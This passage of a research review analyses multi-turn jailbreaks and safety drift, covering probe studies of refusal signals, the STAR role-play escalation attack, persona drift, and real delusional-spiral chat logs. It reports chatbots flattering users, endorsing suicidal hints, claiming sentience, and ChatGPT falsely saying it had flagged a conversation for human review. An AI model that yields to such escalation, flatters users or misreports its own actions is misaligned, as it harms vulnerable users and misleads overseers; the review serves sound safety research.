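Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They ran three families of multi-turn attack on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and measured hidden states at the end of the user's message. They computed their directions from 100 pairs of harmful and harmless goals on matching topics, then tested them on 100 other goals.

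The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC rose from the early turns to the late ones, most clearly in two of the three attack families. Harm was therefore easier to detect in the model's hidden states at the end of an attack than at the beginning.

Husieva and Alvarez tested the model on four kinds of input: the whole conversation, only the latest message, the harmful goal after a matching number of harmless turns, and the whole conversation pasted into a single user message. The signal was clearest with the whole conversation in its original form. Removing the history or pasting it into one message generally weakened the signal, so it did not come from the latest message alone.

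Husieva and Alvarez also compared successful attacks with failed ones to get a second direction, which they treat as a stand-in for refusal. It was only weakly aligned with the harmfulness direction and was less reliable. They infer that multi-turn attacks don't succeed by making harm less detectable in the model's hidden states. If they did, successful attacks should score lower on the harmfulness direction than failed ones, and the two directions should be roughly opposite.

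That inference is plausible but not secure. Success depended on a score for the final reply, so the second direction could partly reflect how well the model answered. Husieva and Alvarez measured the two directions at slightly different positions, which might itself weaken the alignment. They also note that late messages in an attack tend to be more explicit, which may explain the rising AUROC. In that case, we could learn little from the rise about what the earlier conversation did to the model.

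### Why one study finds harm and the other doesn't

Husieva and Alvarez measured hidden states at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues measured them in the model's reply, so both findings could be correct. A model's hidden states could clearly signal harm at the end of a request, then represent the model's own answer as ordinary helpful text.

Position is probably only part of the explanation, because replies don't always look benign. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both positions during three kinds of single-prompt jailbreak. At the prompt, one kind suppressed the refusal signal, another the harmfulness signal, and the third both. Once the model began its reply, the harmfulness signal came back strongly for the first two and more weakly for the third, but the model kept writing the harmful reply.

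The studies also used different yardsticks. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on single exchanges, while Husieva and Alvarez got their clearest results from a direction computed on conversations. Yardsticks made from single prompts can fail badly on conversations. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) studied a harmless property, whether a request leaves out information that the model needs. Classifiers trained on single prompts scored between 0.20 and 0.55 on conversations in three of four models, which is at or below chance. Classifiers trained on conversations scored about 0.93. (A simple classifier that saw only the user's words scored 0.91, so a high score doesn't show that the model has worked out anything beyond what is plain in the text.)

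Sheta and Masoudi (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, provide the most useful comparison, because they applied a single-prompt measure to the user's side of conversations. The measure computes how the network's weights would have to change to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying, then compares that change with the one typical of unsafe prompts. On 149 successful escalating attacks, scoring each message alone distinguished the attacks from ordinary conversations no better than chance (AUROC 0.50). When the measure scored several messages together, the attacks appeared less dangerous than ordinary conversations.

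| Position measured | Yardstick from single prompts | Yardstick from conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Successful escalation looks benign (Sheta and Masoudi) | Harm becomes easier to detect (Husieva and Alvarez) |
| Model's reply | Reply looks more benign with more history (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Not measured in these studies |

The two results for the user's messages disagree, though they should agree if only position mattered. This suggests that the standard for judging harm matters at least as much. Sheta and Masoudi's method also left out the assistant's replies, and some of the harm that Husieva and Alvarez detected may have been in those. It would help a good deal to apply a classifier trained on conversations to the final reply, a measurement that is still missing. If that classifier found the reply harmful, then the reply looks benign only by the standard of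 single prompts.

### A sudden drop in the refusal signal

*State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* tracked the refusal direction during an attack called STAR, which gives the model a professional role and then steers the conversation turn by turn. It reported how the refusal score changed in Llama-3-8B.

| Point in the conversation | Refusal score at the final layer |
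|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | 2.35 |
| After turn 1 | 0.13 |
| After turn 2 | 0.08 |
| After turn 3 | −0.008 |

The score falls every time, which the study describes as a steady decline, but 94% of the fall happened in the first turn, when the attack softened the request and introduced the role. That drop reflects a difference between two ways of asking and could occur in a conversation with only one message. Safety drift requires a change over later turns, which accounted for only 6% of the fall. The researchers also describe one large jump followed by small steps, although they judge the size of the steps partly from a two-dimensional t-SNE map, which doesn't preserve distances reliably.

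An earlier turn by itself seems to have much less effect. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), adding one harmless exchange on the same topic before a harmful request reduced the share of requests that triggered a refusal-related signal only from 93.0% to 89.5%. Because the request stayed the same, this small reduction suggests that the softened wording and the role were the main cause of STAR's first drop.

The small later steps are hard to interpret without a harmless conversation for comparison. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added up the movement of six models' hidden states along a harm-related direction during long tasks. The hidden states also moved during harmless tasks, reflecting things like the stage of the task and the tool in use. On a benchmark where only about a quarter of the steps contained an attack,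 the raw total detected between 7% and 40% of attacks. Correcting for the harmless movement raised this to between 60% and 85%. The STAR researchers likewise warn that harmless technical discussions and creative writing have low refusal scores.

STAR's experiments on the transcript are stronger evidence about conversation. They kept the final request fixed and edited what came before it. Shuffling the earlier scenes or cutting them short made the model less compliant. Inserting a refusal did too, most of all when it came late or replaced the first scene. In-context learning and entrainment both predict this effect of refusals, but an explanation based on length does not.

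Without any accumulated history, STAR's attack still succeeded on 68.5% of requests in one benchmark, down from 94% with it. STAR also replaced the model's refusals in the transcript with harmless stand-ins, which would not happen in a real conversation. Keeping the refusals would probably have made the history less helpful to the attacker.

The abrupt shifts the study reports coincide with names. When the user's message introduced an invented expert, the hidden states at that name predicted especially well whether the model would comply. The model's output also most resembled the prompt at such names. The researchers think that names anchor the model in its new role. A simpler explanation for the second finding may be that a repeated name resembles its first appearance because it is the same word. Contextual entrainment would produce this resemblance whether or not it affected refusals.

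### Whether turn boundaries matter

Bullwinkel and colleagues also pasted each whole conversation, including the assistant's replies, into a single user message. The classifier's results for the final reply were nearly identical, and four of the five attacks still worked on the hardened model, so it apparently made little difference whether the earlier replies appeared as the model's own turns or as text supplied by the user. Hiding the earlier replies from the network made the final reply look more harmful in some of the five cases. It had a much smaller effect in others, where the user's messages were probably the main influence.

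Husieva and Alvarez's result is less clear-cut, since pasting the conversation into one message generally made harm harder to detect. Turn boundaries may therefore matter more while the model reads a request than while it writes the reply. Zhao and colleagues found that refusal appears at the markers closing the user's turn, which also suggests that those markers matter somewhat, but a pasted conversation still ends with such a marker.

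Other studies of hidden states suggest that models keep track of speakers imperfectly. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that models link a person or thing under discussion to others that the same speaker mentioned earlier. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), which tested four kinds of model, found that the style of a text determined which role the network assigned to it, and that the official role markers did not reliably separate one role from another. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) found that 12 of the 25 models it tested had no distinct internal marking for their own messages.

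A conceptual pact depends on who proposed a name and who accepted it. If a model represents its reply the same way even when one person appears to have written the whole exchange, an explanation based on agreement between partners becomes much less convincing. Ordinary priming and in-context learning could still explain the result, since a pasted transcript still shows an assistant complying.

### Consequences for hidden intent and shared wording

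One explanation is that the harmful intent is spread thinly across the conversation, so the last request gets through because it looks harmless. Husieva and Alvarez's results count against this if the model represents the harm and complies anyway. However, the fact that researchers can detect harm in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses that information when it generates a reply. To test this in a conversation, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken the harmfulness signal at a late turn and see whether the refusals changed. Zhao and colleagues did something similar with single requests, but the three main conversation studies did not.

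| Study | What the researchers changed | What they showed it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | The refusal direction | Refusal of single requests |
| Zhao and colleagues | The harmfulness and refusal directions | Judgements of harm and refusal of single requests |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The history before a fixed reply | How the model represents the reply |
| Husieva and Alvarez | How they presented the history | How easily harm can be detected |
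| *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* | The history before a fixed request | Compliance |

The last three studies show only a correlation between hidden states and compliance. STAR's edits to the transcript changed the model's behavior, but the researchers tracked the refusal score in separate runs. The fall in the score could therefore have caused the compliance or been another result of the same conversation.

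None of these studies measured how many words the user and the model shared, so they can't show whether shared wording moved the hidden states. Bullwinkel and colleagues' design would suit a paraphrase test, keeping the final reply and rewording the earlier turns without changing their content. If the reply's hidden states then looked more harmful, researchers could switch off the entrainment heads while the model processed the original conversation and check for the same shift.

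## Drift in long conversations without an attacker

People converge on the same words without trying to, so if shared wording loosens a model's refusals, it should do so in ordinary conversations as well as in attacks. Ordinary conversations are harder to study because few of them include a request that the model would refuse. Most researchers have instead measured other things, such as whether a model keeps its usual character, stays on task or sticks to a correct answer.

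### Persona drift

Persona drift is the movement of a model's internal state away from its usual assistant character. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured it in three open chat models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts, and recorded its hidden states while it answered questions in each role. They then computed a direction by subtraction, much as the refusal studies did:

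Assistant Axis = average state as the default assistant − average state across the played roles

A reply scores high on this axis if the model's hidden states resemble those of the ordinary assistant.

Lu and colleagues then had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users with a backstory and a topic. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains. During coding and writing help, the tested models moved slightly but stayed within the assistant's normal range. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well outside it. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

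Length alone can't explain the difference, because the coding conversations could also run to 15 turns. Shared vocabulary doesn't obviously explain it either, because a programmer and a chatbot discussing the same code also share many terms. However, Lu and colleagues didn't measure wording.

### The latest message or the whole history

Lu and colleagues studied what moves a model along the axis by converting each user message into numbers that represent its meaning. These numbers predicted the model's position in its next reply well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77 (1 would be perfect prediction), but predicted the change from its previous reply poorly, with an R² of 0.10.

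An invented example shows why the combination matters. Suppose the ordinary assistant is at 10 on the axis. In the third column below, the model's position depends only on the latest message. In the fourth, each emotional message moves the model down by 2 and each coding message moves it up by 2.

| Turn | User's message | Position if only the latest message matters | Position if the pushes add up |
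|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coding | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | Emotional | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | Emotional | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | Emotional | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | Coding | 10 | 6 |

In the third column, an emotional message always puts the model at 4, whether that is a change of −6 or 0. In the fourth, it always moves the model by −2, to 8, 6 or 4. The measured pattern looks much more like the third column. The models seem to respond mostly to the user's latest message, with little carried over from earlier turns, which also fits the flat rate of echoing in studies of convergence.

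Models moved furthest from the assistant persona when users pressed them to reflect on their own workings, asked what their experience was like, requested a particular literary voice, or disclosed emotional distress. They stayed close to it when users asked technical or how-to questions, or requested editing or other well-defined tasks.

But the latest message itself depends on the history, as Lu and colleagues point out. A simulated user who complains that the model is "still hedging" is reacting to its earlier replies, so the conversation could influence the model indirectly by changing what the user writes next. The analysis also pooled messages from all four domains. Messages about code are easy to distinguish from messages about grief, so some of the high R² may just reflect differences between domains. A cleaner test would give the model the same late message with and without the preceding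 conversation, as Bullwinkel and colleagues did with a fixed reply.

One of Lu and colleagues' case studies suggests that drift can also reverse. A jailbreak told Qwen to act as an information broker who helped with insider trading, and Qwen began far from the assistant end of the axis. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the normal range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered unethical requests before. The reversal is consistent with the model responding to the latest messages, but also with the Bayesian account of character, since a run of ordinary helpful answers is evidence of an ordinary assistant.

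### Whether persona drift leads to harmful answers

A model's persona can drift without making the model unsafe. For example, a model can write like a poet and still refuse to help with ransomware. Lu and colleagues tested the connection by combining 275 role prompts with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 first turns. They then paired each first turn separately with each of 440 harmful questions. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the model answered harmfully on the second turn, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52.

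A correlation of that size accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variation. The character also matters, since "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Replies close to the assistant end very rarely led to harm.

The role prompts created these positions on the first turn, so the correlation doesn't show that a model that drifts during a conversation about grief will start answering dangerous questions. To test that, researchers could ask the same harmful question at turn 1 of some such conversations and at turn 15 of others.

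Lu and colleagues also tried to limit the drift with a method they call activation capping, which changes a hidden state h only when its score on the axis v falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the score. If the threshold is 5 and the score is 2, the formula adds 3 units of v, which raises the score to 5. If the score is 7, nothing changes. Capping reduced harmful answers to role-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall performance on four tests of ability.

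Lu and colleagues also replayed some long conversations that were not deliberate attacks, with capping switched on and the user's messages unchanged. In one, Llama had gradually drifted until it endorsed a distressed user's hints at suicide. With capping, it identified the hints as signs of serious distress. In another, Qwen had told a user with growing delusions that they were "touching the edges of something real". With capping, it no longer encouraged the delusions.

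The replays are better evidence of cause than the correlation because Lu and colleagues changed only the hidden states. But there were few replays, and the team had also used them to check its choice of settings. The simulated users may not behave like real ones, and none of the three models was a leading model even when the study appeared.

### Drift that levels off

Even if a model does drift, it may not keep drifting. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More*, compared three small or medium-sized open models with GPT-4.1 at each turn of a conversation. They measured the difference between the models' next-word probabilities:

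D_t = Σ q_t(y) log [ q_t(y) / p_t(y) ]

Here q_t(y) is the tested model's probability for token y at turn t, p_t(y) is GPT-4.1's, and the sum covers all tokens. D_t is 0 if the two models make identical predictions.

In one task, a model had to keep to three bullet points in a formal tone while the user increasingly asked for a chattier style. In another, the tested models played customers who wanted to buy something or change a flight. The divergence fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. Reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 usually lowered the divergence, and reduced the estimated steady level for Llama-3.1-8B from 20.4 to 17.6.

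Dongre and colleagues argue that something pulls the models back when they stray. Their evidence is that high divergence at one turn tended to precede a fall at the next. But the same happens with dice, where a six is usually followed by a lower number although nothing pulls the dice back. The flat trend, though it covers only about ten turns, is more convincing than the proposed restoring force.

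The study measures consistency with a goal, not safety, and its method would miss some kinds of drift. It compares the tested model with GPT-4.1, which read the same conversation along with the original goal. If the conversation had made both models more compliant by the same amount, the divergence between them would have stayed the same.

Even if the risk per turn levels off, the total risk can keep growing. If p_t, the chance that a model gives way at turn t, settled at 2%, a user who kept asking would succeed within 50 further turns about 64% of the time.

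### Abrupt and gradual changes

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied when models abandon a correct answer. Nine models answered exam-style questions, and a simulated user then challenged each correct answer up to eight times, for example by citing an expert or claiming that everyone disagreed. The data covered 36,951 turns. The deliberate pressure made these conversations unusual, but the user never asked for anything dangerous.

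They used survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live. Its central quantity is the hazard:

h(t) = P(first wrong answer at turn t | no wrong answer before t)

The hazard is the same kind of quantity as p_t, with a wrong answer in place of a granted request. Li, Krishnan and Padman estimated how it varied with the change in meaning from one user message to the next, and with the running total of these changes. The hazard was much higher with abrupt changes, nearly five times as high for GPT-4o. A large total appeared to protect the models, with the expected time to a wrong answer 1.4 to 2.6 times as long.

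The second result is doubtful. The same paper reports that conversations in the top quarter for total change lasted a median of 4.2 rounds before a wrong answer, compared with at least 7.8 in the low-risk group. A total can only grow as a conversation continues, so conversations that go longer without a wrong answer have more time to accumulate change. Unless the analysis fully allows for this, gradual change will look protective even if it has no effect.

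The challenges all concerned the same question, so the abrupt changes in meaning were probably switches from one kind of pressure to another, such as from a polite query to an emotional appeal, rather than changes of topic in the usual sense. If so, the kind of pressure might matter more than the abruptness.

The study provides little evidence about refusals, since changing an answer about law or chemistry is a failure of consistency rather than a loosened refusal. But researchers could easily adapt its method by recording the first turn at which a model grants a request it had refused, then estimating whether shared vocabulary, earlier compliance or conversation length raises the hazard of this happening. Li, Krishnan and Padman's risk monitor gave a warning before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that went wrong, and raised a false alarm in 19% of those that didn't.

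### A formula for tipping points

Two physicists at George Washington University have proposed a formula for when a model's output turns bad. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, use three averages of hidden states. B comes from sample phrases of desirable output, D from phrases of undesirable output, and C from the conversation so far. If C overlaps more with D than with B, the formula predicts undesirable output at once. Otherwise, desirable output comes first and may give way after n* sentences or phrases:

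n* = [ C·(D − B) ] / [ B·(B − D) ] × exp( B·(C − B) )

For example, let C overlap with B by 3 and with D by 1. Each desirable sentence adds another B to the conversation. If B overlaps with itself by 1 and with D by 1.5, each addition raises the desirable score by 1 and the undesirable score by 1.5, so the two scores are equal after four sentences. This is the value of the fraction in the formula. The exponential term adjusts for how strongly the network's attention weights the earlier text against the new text, and here it raises the number of sentences to about 30. If B overlaps more with itself than with D, the output never becomes undesirable.

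News outlets covered this formula when the journal *Patterns* published the work in October 2026, including Europa Press in *Una sencilla fórmula matemática predice cuándo los chatbots de IA se descontrolarán* (2026). In the main test, seven models each answered three loaded questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. The formula correctly predicted, in 19 of 21 cases, whether undesirable content would come immediately or later.

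That is a modest test for such a broad claim. The largest of the seven models has 12 billion parameters, and none is a modern chatbot. The forecast also used the first token of the model's answer. Johnson and Huo compare their success rate with 50%, but if most answers turned bad immediately, always predicting "immediately" would have scored much higher. The test covers a shift within one reply, not drift over a conversation. For leading chatbots, Johnson and Huo mostly match general features of other people's results to terms in the formula, which is far weaker evidence than a forecast. "Undesirable" also covers false as well as harmful output, so the formula only partly concerns safety.

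### Conversations with real users

Johnson and Huo's other main test used real conversations from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026). The 391,562 messages came from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, and a language model labelled each message for 28 kinds of content. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. These claims, and declarations of romantic interest, were much more common in longer conversations.

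Moore and colleagues suggest that safeguards in these areas may weaken over many turns. They also note that the causation could be reversed, since a user who thinks a chatbot loves them has a reason to keep talking. They selected logs with evidence of delusions, so the sample can't show how often such conversations happen or how similar ones turn out well.

Johnson and Huo used the labels in a regression to test what predicts an undesirable reply. The regression measured harmful content more directly than their test on loaded questions, but it didn't use the formula or any hidden states.

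| Feature of the conversation so far | Odds ratio for an undesirable reply |
|---|---|
| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.7 |
| User's latest message was undesirable | 2.7 |
| Length | 1.04 (no clear effect) |

Johnson and Huo conclude that the content of the conversation history matters more than its length or the latest message. This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found that the latest message matters most. But Lu and colleagues used a detailed representation of that message's meaning, while Johnson and Huo used only a label for whether it was undesirable. Messages with the same label can differ greatly, so the history may help predict the reply partly because it shows what kind of message the latest one is.

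The result for length is also unclear. If longer conversations accumulate more undesirable content, and that content encourages more of it, then length matters, but its effect would disappear in a regression that controls for the share of undesirable content. The regression is still evidence against length having much effect by itself. It is also consistent with in-context learning, though some users may instead have steered every part of a conversation towards the same delusion.

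When a user's messages are scripted in advance, they don't change in response to the model. For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages in order. The imaginary user moved gradually from odd experiences to psychotic ideas involving technology. Three Claude 4.5 models began treating this as a mental health problem by day 6, six other models did so only from day 21 onwards, and four never did. The two GPT-5.1 models came to recognise the problem but never advised the user to step away from the chatbot.

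Eleven of the 15 models eventually showed more recognition of the danger as the conversation went on, which is roughly the opposite of safety drift. The messages also became more alarming, so the improvement may have come from clearer warning signs rather than the longer history. Each model had only one conversation. Another study, by Nicholls and colleagues, found safety drift in some models. According to MINT Research's *Alignment Failures and Control* (2026), GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro elaborated on delusional ideas as the history accumulated. Their developers have since retired all three.

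A history of everyday use can also make a model more agreeable, without any delusion or escalation. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave models two weeks of real context from 38 users and compared their answers with answers given without it. The context often made the models more sycophantic, meaning they affirmed the user too readily. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the context was artificial and not from a real user, so learning about the person can't be the whole explanation. Models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could accurately infer it. This comparison varied the history directly, although agreeing too readily is different from granting a dangerous request.

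### OpenAI's statement and the Brooks transcript

In an August 2025 statement quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, OpenAI acknowledged that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows longer. The company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

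This statement is close to the definition of safety drift, and it comes from a company with access to far more conversations than any outside researcher. But it includes no rate, number of messages or cause, so it fits every explanation considered here. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described updates for noticing risk that emerges over time through subtle cues. Those updates seem to address scattered signs of danger at least as much as a loss of safety training.

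The best-known individual case is that of Allan Brooks. Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT convinced him that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, analysed the transcript of more than a million words. Adler recounts in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that Brooks eventually asked ChatGPT to report its own behaviour to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review, but it had no ability to do so.

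Adler also ran automatic classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a sample of 200 showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed a model that was too eager to agree (Fortune, 2025). A single percentage can't show whether agreement grew over the conversation. If ChatGPT agreed with Brooks that readily from the first day, his case is one of sycophancy sustained for a month, and safety drift need not have played any part. Running the same classifiers on the early and late parts of the transcript would help show whether ChatGPT's behavior drifted or was sycophantic from the start.
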